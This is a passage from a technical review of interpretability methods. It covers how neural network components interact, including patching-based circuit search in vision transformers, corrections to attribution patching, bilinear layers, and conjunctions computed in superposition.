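| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 (19) | +1.06 | +1.08 (2) |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 | +1.21 (1) |

Noising greatly underestimates the head that best restores the answer on its own, while denoising assigns almost no importance to the other two, whose outputs help only when other heads can use them. A single number per head therefore can't describe both kinds of contribution.

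A head's interaction term also doesn't identify the components it interacts with. Four backup heads that resemble the name-copying heads had negative terms, which suggests the two groups are redundant with each other. But three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the researchers removed the main name-copying heads. Researchers have to patch components jointly to find out which ones depend on each other.

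Joint patching can show redundancy that separate scores miss. In the greater-than task, the model has to choose an end year later than the start year. Removing one MLP block from GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and removing a different one alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 total of the separate drops, so each block had partly compensated for the loss of the other.

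A more surprising result comes from the indirect object task. Replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and hurt by 1.08 when it isn't. By the four-run formula, the interaction between the two groups is 4.75 + 1.44 − 3.68, or about +2.5. (Vaidvanathan and colleagues give interactions between patched components the opposite sign.)

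All of these measurements come from language models or compiled transformers, not vision networks. The derivation doesn't depend on the input being text, so it also applies to vision transformers. But the size of the interactions in a language model is not evidence of their size in a vision network.

### Finding circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, brought patching-based circuit search to vision transformers with a method called Vi-CD. They studied OpenCLIP, an implementation of CLIP, and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels. In their graphs, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge is one component's contribution to another's input through the residual stream. All the heads in a layer share one input node, which greatly reduces the number of edges to test.

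Corrupting an image is harder than changing a word. Żukowska and colleagues used photographs in which a segmentation model had located the object and an inpainting model had replaced it with plausible background. Network edges that carry only background information therefore change little between the original and inpainted versions. For each circuit, they used 128 photographs of one class that the network had classified correctly.

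Vi-CD is a greedy search with noising. It starts from the whole network running on the original photographs and tests one edge at a time by replacing the edge's contribution with the one from the inpainted version. If the logit for the correct class hardly changes, the search removes the edge and keeps it removed while testing the rest.

In ViT-B, the resulting circuits kept fewer than 10% of the edges and classified the target class almost perfectly. However, this test used only images of the target class, so a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would score 100% when zebra was the target.

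A separate experiment gives better evidence that the edges matter. Writing a misleading word on an image can make CLIP models name the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for this effect in OpenCLIP and suppressed the text-related directions along their edges. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on images without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the same number of edges outside the circuits didn't reduce successful attacks until it badly damaged the network's performance. Because all of a circuit's edges were changed together, the experiment doesn't show whether their effects are additive.

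### Why faster methods found larger circuits

Vi-CD has to run the network at least once for every edge it tests. Attribution patching is a much faster approximation that multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

Here M is the output and δ is the change that patching would make. One backward pass, which computes the gradients, is enough to score every component. The method is called edge attribution patching (EAP) when it is applied to edges. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

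Żukowska and colleagues compared the three methods on the same graphs. Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. In ViT-B, EAP performed about as well as removing edges at random.

OR-like redundancy would produce this ranking. The table shows EAP and EAP-IG scores for the AND and OR gates, where the two inputs have the same score.

| Gate | Exact noising effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
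|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

EAP gives both inputs of the OR a score of 0, so a circuit built from its scores omits both and fails to preserve the output. EAP-IG gives each input half the credit, so it tends to keep both. Vi-CD keeps only one, which preserves the output with fewer edges.

But the ranking could have other causes. A gradient also gives the wrong estimate for an edge whose effect is nonlinear but additive. If the output is a² and a falls from 1 to 0, the gradient at a = 1 predicts a drop of 2, but the true drop is 1. EAP could therefore rank edges badly even in a network whose edges all contribute additively.

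The search procedures also differ. Vi-CD measures each edge after removing earlier ones, while EAP and EAP-IG score all the edges once and then remove the lowest-scoring ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure each edge's exact noising effect with all the other edges intact and keep the highest-scoring edges. The difference between this method and EAP would come from errors in the gradient approximation. The remaining difference from Vi-CD would come from measuring edges after earlier removals, which helps only if the edges' effects depend on one another.

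### Different circuits for the same class

Żukowska and colleagues also ran Vi-CD 20 times for each of ten classes, with a different set of 128 photographs each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either. For example, two circuits with 100 edges each that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8.

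They interpret the differences as genuine redundancy, similar to the OR structures in language models. This is plausible because, according to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a greedy noising search keeps only one input of an OR. A small difference between two sets of photographs could determine which input it keeps.

Sampling noise could also explain the differences. An edge whose effect is close to the removal threshold may be kept with one set of photographs and removed with another, even if nothing else in the network can replace it. The overlap increased steadily as the number of photographs per circuit rose from 8 to 128, as noise would predict. But redundancy could also produce this increase, since more precise measurements could make the choice between redundant edges more consistent.

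A direct test would take two edges that seem to replace each other across runs and remove them from the full network, first separately and then together. If they are redundant, removing both will do more damage than the two separate removals added together.

Żukowska and colleagues don't report the interaction term for any component, but their pairs of photographs would be suitable for measuring it. ViT-B has 144 attention heads, so applying the four-run formula to all of them would take 290 runs per pair. Painting out a whole object changes the input much more than swapping one word, so the interactions could be larger than in the language tasks, which use very similar prompts.

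### Joining the circuits for two classes

If circuits are compositional, combining the circuits for two classes should give a circuit that can distinguish those classes. Żukowska and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP with the same ten classes. They kept only circuits that were more than 80% accurate on their own class, then formed eight unions for each pair of classes. They ran each union on photographs of both classes, without further training, and compared it with similarly sized random sets of edges.

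They report that the unions can distinguish the classes and conclude that the network organises its computation into separable mechanisms. This test is harder than the one for single circuits, because a union that always gave the same answer would misclassify half the photographs.

They also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes. Most of the edges in these circuits appeared in both classes' separate circuits. The two circuits in a union may therefore share many of their edges, which would make them easier to join without disrupting either.

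The result is only weak evidence of additivity. Each photograph belongs to one of the two classes, so the test doesn't measure how the network responds to both objects in the same image. Accuracy also doesn't reflect interactions too small to change the answer. If a union lowered the logit for "church" from 10 to 6 while every other logit stayed below 5, the accuracy wouldn't change.

### Correcting the gradient approximation

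One remedy for attribution patching is to include the curvature that a gradient ignores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the component's activation. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, so the method doesn't need to compute the whole matrix. For large changes, it can divide δ into K steps and recalculate both terms at each step. The bound on the remaining error then falls in proportion to 1/K².

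The table gives some of their results, all from language models. The error is the average for the five components with the largest true patching effects, relative to the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
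| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The three methods use one, two and ten backward passes per head and prompt. A single correction made the estimate for Pythia-410M much worse, because the change in activation was too large for one step. With five steps, the error on factual recall in Gemma was still about 41%.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and use the ratio to flag components with unreliable scores. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

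The curvature has to be computed over the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang also tried using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own non-linear function, but it had almost no correlation with the network's curvature (0.04) and gave errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

For a unit in a ReLU network, this correction usually changes nothing, because the second derivatives of the unit's pre-activation are zero almost everywhere, for the same reason that pixel Hessians are. Splitting the change into several steps can still help, because the gradient changes when a step crosses a threshold.

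Even a perfect correction does not reveal which components interact. Suppose the output is the product ab, both features are 1 in the clean run, and both are 0 in the corrupted run. Attribution patching correctly predicts that corrupting either feature alone lowers the output by 1. The second-order terms for a and b are both zero, so there is nothing to correct. But corrupting both features also lowers the output by 1, rather than by 2, the sum of their separate effects. The difference comes from the cross term between a and b, which the correction leaves out. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure all such terms grows with the square of the number of components.

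### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues propose addressing interactions more directly by running both noising and denoising for every connection and adding the two effects. An AND input then gets credit from noising, an OR input from denoising, and an ADDER input from both. The extra computation is modest, since each connection needs two interventions instead of one.

They tested the combined search on three tasks in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as those found by noising alone, and removing them did more damage to the model. For the gradient method, the combined search also made the circuits more faithful.

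The circuits were also more consistent across random seeds. For 1,000-connection circuits on the indirect object task, the average number of connections that differed between two circuits fell by about 22 with the greedy search and 90 with a method that learns which connections to keep. Redundancy therefore caused at least part of the variation between runs in GPT-2 small. Running the combined search on ViT-B would show whether the same is true of the circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found.

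The two searches can also sort the connections by gate type. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. In the indirect object circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of each type, but ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

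However, the ADDER label doesn't guarantee additivity. A connection gets this label whenever both effects exceed the threshold, even if they are 0.4 and 1. An XOR also gets it, because noising and denoising each change its output by 1, yet its interaction is −2. In a vision network, the search could therefore label the opposing pathways of a circuit like InceptionV1's dog-head circuit as additive. Keeping the sign of each effect would prevent this mistake, because restoring one input of an XOR raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present.

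## Explanations that state the combination explicitly

Masking and patching can show that two parts interact, but most explanations give each part a separate score. Some methods instead include the combination in the explanation.

### Logical formulas over concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit by a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their method needs photographs in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts. It turns the unit's activations into a yes-or-no mask by keeping only the positions with the highest 0.5% of values. It then compares this mask M with the mask C of pixels where a formula is true:

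$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

This score, intersection over union, is 1 if the masks coincide and 0 if they don't overlap.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search. It scores every single concept, keeps the best few, joins each to another concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, and again keeps the best few. In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some gain was to be expected, because a search that allows long formulas can still return a short one. Even with up to ten concepts, the two masks disagreed on about 90% of their combined area on average.

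An interaction depends on the sizes of the responses, which the threshold discards, so a formula with an AND in it is not enough to show an interaction. The table illustrates this with two invented units.

| Parts present | Additive unit | Conjunction unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Windows | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, each unit is on only when both parts are present, so it behaves like an AND. With a threshold of 0.5, the additive unit behaves like an OR. Its interaction is 0 at either threshold.

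AND also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The formula is true or false at each pixel, so "windows AND wheels" covers only pixels that belong to both a window and a wheel, and there are hardly any. AND is useful for labels that can overlap, such as an object and its colour, but not for two parts that are side by side.

As a result, the search can return an OR for a unit that needs both parts. Suppose a unit responds only to whole cars, and its mask covers 100 pixels of each car, including 30 window pixels and 20 wheel pixels. The collection contains 100 photographs of cars and ten of loose wheels, with 20 wheel pixels each. "Windows OR wheels" matches 5,000 pixels out of a combined area of 10,200, for an IoU of 0.49. "Windows AND wheels" scores 0 because no pixel is both window and wheel.

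Harth (2022) added an operator for spatial closeness, so a formula can include a condition such as "a wheel near a window". The operator doesn't specify which part is on top, and thresholding the unit's activations still hides any interaction between the parts. Researchers could keep the labels but compare the unit's raw activations on images with neither part, each part alone, and both. They would have to make sure that each part was equally clear whether it appeared alone or with the other.

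### Reading interactions from a bilinear layer

Another approach is to build a network whose combinations are easier to read. In the bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. If x is the list of inputs, hidden unit a computes

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$$

An output of the layer adds up the hidden units with weights $u_a$. Multiplying out the products gives a sum over pairs of inputs, known as a quadratic form:

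$$\text{output} = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad Q = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are equal, $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ can each take the average of the two without changing the output. For the product xy, this gives

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are zero, so neither input has any effect alone. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the four-image formula gives any pair an interaction of $2Q_{ij}$, which is 1 here.

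Because no term involves three inputs, this number is the same whatever the other inputs are. Each pair therefore needs only one number, unlike in the earlier unit ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5), where the number for a and b depends on c.

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) explains why an ordinary ReLU layer has no such table. The layer's output is m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and m(x) contains a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Finding m(x) requires computing the layer's response first, which Sharkey calls circular. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is another weighted sum of the inputs.

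Sharkey concludes that the way a ReLU layer builds its features is "non-decomposable". This is a little strong for a single unit, since its weights and bias determine exactly when it turns on. But whether it turns on can depend on all the inputs at once, and this condition doesn't split into separate conditions on pairs of inputs.

### Patterns instead of pairs

A layer with 500 inputs has about 125,000 pairs, too many to inspect one at a time. Pearce and colleagues therefore break Q into eigenvectors, which are patterns of inputs that contribute separately to the output:

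$$\text{output} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the sign and strength of the pattern $e_i$. The product xy has eigenvalues of +½ and −½:

$$xy = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

Even this simple AND needs two patterns, one of which is subtracted. If only x is 1, the two terms each have size ¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

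Dropping a pattern to simplify the explanation can therefore change the interaction. With only the positive pattern, the output is ¼ for each input alone and 1 for both together, so the interaction falls from 1 to ½.

### Bilinear image classifiers

In the digit and clothing classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained, each class had its own table Q. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The two strongest positive patterns detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5 in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. Negative patterns detected features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

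The negative patterns could determine the classification. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network classified it correctly because the negative patterns suppressed 5 much less than the other digits. An explanation that listed only the positive patterns would have left out this reason.

The leading patterns were also stable across separate training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Keeping only a handful of patterns lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. A few patterns are therefore enough to classify the digits, but they may not preserve every interaction, because a truncated table can get an interaction wrong and still give the correct digit the highest score.

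Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a problem with a known answer. A network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture with black and white reversed. One pattern was enough to solve the task. Its positive region matched the picture, its negative region matched the reversed version, and the two partly cancelled if both were active. Earlier researchers had worked out how an ordinary network did this, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues used only the weights, but their method doesn't work on the original network, so they had to train a bilinear one.

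This task also showed the value of biases. With biases b and c, a hidden unit computes

$$(w \cdot x + b)(v \cdot x + c) = (w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) + c\,(w \cdot x) + b\,(v \cdot x) + bc$$

The two middle terms let inputs contribute separately, and the last term can act as a threshold, but training often failed to use this flexibility.

To check that the patterns affect the network's output, Pearce and colleagues used them to design masks and added these to images. They computed the masks from the weights without running the network. Masks based on patterns for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions of the same masks, and made the network output "3" more often. This is good evidence that the patterns affect the output, but it doesn't test any particular pair of inputs.

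Pearce and colleagues' clearest example of an AND comes from a small language model trained on simple stories. One feature helps reverse the expected sentiment after a word like "not". In the feature's table of input interactions, negation features interact strongly with features that favour negative words, while neither kind has much effect alone. An approximation using the table's two strongest patterns had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 in cases where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

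### The cost of bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues compared the performance of bilinear layers and SwiGLU layers in language models, not image classifiers. SwiGLU, a common type of layer, also multiplies two weighted sums but first applies a nonlinear function to one of them. After the same number of passes through the data, a six-layer model had a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU (lower is better). After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

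They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B. The curved function in SwiGLU is z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes a straight line when β is 0. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same extra training without the conversion.

The conversion works because SwiGLU already contains a product. Units in InceptionV1 each compute only one weighted sum, so there is no second sum to multiply it by. A researcher would have to train a bilinear replacement, and its weights would show how the replacement combines windows and wheels, which might differ from how the original network does.

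Depth also makes the tables harder to use. Two stacked bilinear layers can multiply four inputs together, and three can multiply eight. Each layer's table remains exact, but claims about the image again involve larger groups of its parts. The tables also require a meaningful output to explain. In a shallow classifier, that output can be a class, but in deeper networks Pearce and colleagues rely on sparse autoencoders, which they have to train on data.

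### Learned features in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses learned features to describe the original network's computation without replacing the network. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of three transformers, namely CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on ImageNet labels. They labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. At every layer, they and 16 students without expertise in the field found the learned features easier to interpret than individual units in a blind comparison.

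Many early features respond to patterns within one patch. For example, a detector for L-shaped corners responds when a corner lies entirely within a patch but not when the grid splits it across several. Later features respond to things like animal foreheads, even when the foreheads look very different.

To connect the features into a circuit, the method estimates how much an earlier feature u affects an output m through a later feature d:

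$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The method first selects the features in the last layer that most affect the class logit. It then works backwards, keeping the features in each layer that connect most strongly to those already selected. The output m can also be the activation of a single feature, which gives a circuit for that feature.

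One such circuit builds a detector for the upper half of curves. Contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, and the line and simpler curve detectors together feed the final one. The sequence resembles the curve circuits in InceptionV1, even though the two networks are built very differently. In another circuit, sharp position detectors combine into broader ones, which help activate a feature for the left side of an object.

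A circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with green features, adds round shapes around layer 6, and reaches a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The study describes this feature as combining colour and shape. It might be a conjunction that requires both, or a green object that isn't round might partly activate it. One photograph of a green, round apple can't show which is true.

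The study tests each circuit by keeping its features and setting every other feature to its median. Faithfulness is the share of the class logit that remains, averaged over circuits of many sizes.

| Circuit | Labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random learned features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Individual units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Learned features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
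| Learned features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The correction either blocks or rescales some paths through attention and normalisation that make gradients noisy. With it, the method identifies sets of features that preserve most of the output. But during the test, the selected features still pass through the original attention heads and MLP blocks, which can combine them non-additively. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that the effects of the connections in the diagram combine additively.

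### What the connections leave out

The connections are additive only as an approximation for one image. For that image, the corrected gradients split the output into contributions from features and biases, but the circuit shows only the features. The circuit therefore has the same problem as the completeness test with the AND unit ReLU(a + b − 1.5). If a and b have medians of 0, the connections sum to 2 when both parts are present and are both 0 when only one is, so neither image's diagram shows that the unit needs both parts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes the bias contribution as reflecting higher-order interactions between features and leaves it for future work.

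The diagrams also average each feature over all the patches. This makes them small enough to read and about 200 times faster to compute, but loses information about how the parts are arranged. Suppose a transformer has features for wheels, windows, the top of the image and the bottom. A normal car and one with its wheels and windows swapped could have the same four averages, because the averages don't record which part is at the top.

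Summing over patches can also hide effects. A wheel below a window might raise a car feature's activation, while a wheel above a window lowers it. In a photograph of one car parked above another, the two effects could cancel and leave almost no connection from wheels to cars. The study acknowledges that some interactions between patches may be important.

The circuits can still help find features to edit. In a circuit for freight cars, three features contributed to the class: containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't define them. Removing one misleading feature for each of seven classes made the network better at telling the real objects from images with only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. This edit depends on finding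 the right feature and doesn't require the connections to be additive.

### Conjunctions without a unit of their own

Every explanation described so far needs a target, such as a unit, a class or a learned feature. But a network can compute a conjunction without dedicating a unit to it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* for binary features that rarely occur together.

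Their task is to compute the AND of every pair among m features. The obvious solution uses one unit for each pair, ReLU(a + b − 1), so 1,000 features need 499,500 units. In their construction, each unit instead takes input from a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of those features are present.

No single unit identifies the pair a and b, because many different pairs can activate each unit. A later layer detects whether a and b are present together by averaging all the units that take input from both. For example, there might be ten such units, one of which also takes input from c.

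| Features present | Nine units | Unit that includes c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

The average is close to the correct answer of 0 or 1, and the errors come from other features that are present. These errors stay small if few features are present at once and the subsets overlap little.

The number of units needed to compute all pairwise ANDs of $m$ inputs depends on how the network stores those inputs. If each input has its own unit, the number grows only as a power of $\log m$. If the inputs are in superposition, a single layer needs about $\sqrt{m}$ units, according to a theorem by Hänni and colleagues. Their summary gives a larger figure of about $m^{2/3}$, which applies to deep networks that correct errors between steps.

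For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and there are about 500 billion pairs. But these formulas omit factors that can be enormous. The proof sketch for inputs with their own units includes a factor of $(\log m)^8$, which is about 1.3 billion for a million features. The results show how the number of units needed grows for very large $m$, so they don't predict how many a real layer would need.

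### Readable does not mean used

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents every pairwise AND in this way. For each pair of features, some weighted sum of the units is close to 1 when both are present and close to 0 otherwise. This is true even if no later layer uses the result.

A researcher could therefore train a linear classifier to read "windows and wheels" from a layer even if the network ignores that combination. Changing the direction the classifier finds and observing the effect gives stronger evidence that the network uses it. For the same reason, editing the "same" direction in Lepori and colleagues' transformers was more informative than reading the relation from their activations.

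There is also a limit on how many chosen conjunctions a network can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that has to produce a specified list of m′ ANDs. Its weights have to distinguish that list from all the other possible lists, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n inputs and n units has n² weights. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, then n must be at least on the order of

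$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

Equivalently, n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n chosen features. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to this limit. The construction for all pairs can use fewer units because it doesn't have to specify which pairs to compute. The weights that read out the answer select the pair, and the unit count doesn't include those weights.

### Decoding a trained network

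These constructions show that superposed conjunctions are possible, but they don't show that training produces them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for them in small trained networks. One network had 16 binary inputs, grouped into eight separate pairs, with 16 hidden units and one output. It learned to output "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were true.

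The network's weights looked disordered until Adler and colleagues placed the inputs of each pair side by side and selected the hidden units with positive weights on the output. In those units, the two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights. The units that received positive weights from both inputs formed the pair's "feature channel". For example, the channel for inputs 3 and 11 consisted of units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.

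Unit 4 also belonged to the channels of three other pairs, including inputs 0 and 4. It responded to inputs 3 and 11 together, but also to inputs 3 and 4, which were not a pair. The channels of inputs 3 and 4 shared only units 0 and 4. If we simplify the positive weights to 1 and the biases to −1, the responses are as follows.

| Inputs present | Correct answer | Unit 4 | Sum of the six units |
|---|---|---|---|
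| 3 alone | False | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | False | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 11 | True | 1 | 6 |

The network distinguished true pairs from false ones by how many units responded. Hidden units with negative output weights helped. One of these, unit 3, had positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it pushed the answer towards "false" when both were present. Its weight from input 11 was negative, so inputs 3 and 11 largely cancelled.

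Adler and colleagues could also recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. They matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar in absolute value. This recovered nearly every pair when the network had enough training data to learn the task well.

The overlap was not necessary, since 16 hidden units were enough for each of the eight pairs to have its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping solutions because they far outnumber the solutions without overlap. In another experiment, the networks learned formulas made from groups of four inputs. Errors began to accumulate when the number of groups reached the number of hidden units.

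### Explaining a conjunction spread over many units

An explanation can be right about unit 4 but wrong about the network's computation. The four-image test on unit 4 gives the false pair (3 and 4) an interaction of 1, the same as the true pair (3 and 11). A logical formula for the unit would also have to include combinations that the network as a whole rejects. In the simplified table, removing the unit would lower the response to the true pair only from 6 to 5, so the unit would seem unimportant.

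The same test works better on a weighted sum of units. In the simplified table, the sum of the six units has an interaction of 6 for the true pair and 2 for the false one. But the researcher has to know which units to add. Sorting the weights is easy with eight known pairs, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features or combinations to look for in a photograph classifier.

In a bilinear layer, the table Q for an output already adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, so a conjunction spread across many of them appears as one entry. The researcher doesn't have to find the hidden units that work together, but still has to choose a meaningful output.

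Most of the evidence for these spread-out conjunctions comes from proofs and small networks that compute Boolean formulas. Adler and colleagues also decoded a network trained on a one-dimensional version of a vision task, but they did not decode an ordinary image classifier. Features in photographs vary in strength, and one strong feature can turn on an AND unit by itself. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, a lone feature with a strength of 2 would activate every unit it feeds as much as a true pair does, so the network's output would falsely indicate that every other feature was present with it. A trained network could learn different thresholds or weights that prevent this, so we can't infer from a proof for 0s and 1s how an image classifier would respond to a strong feature.
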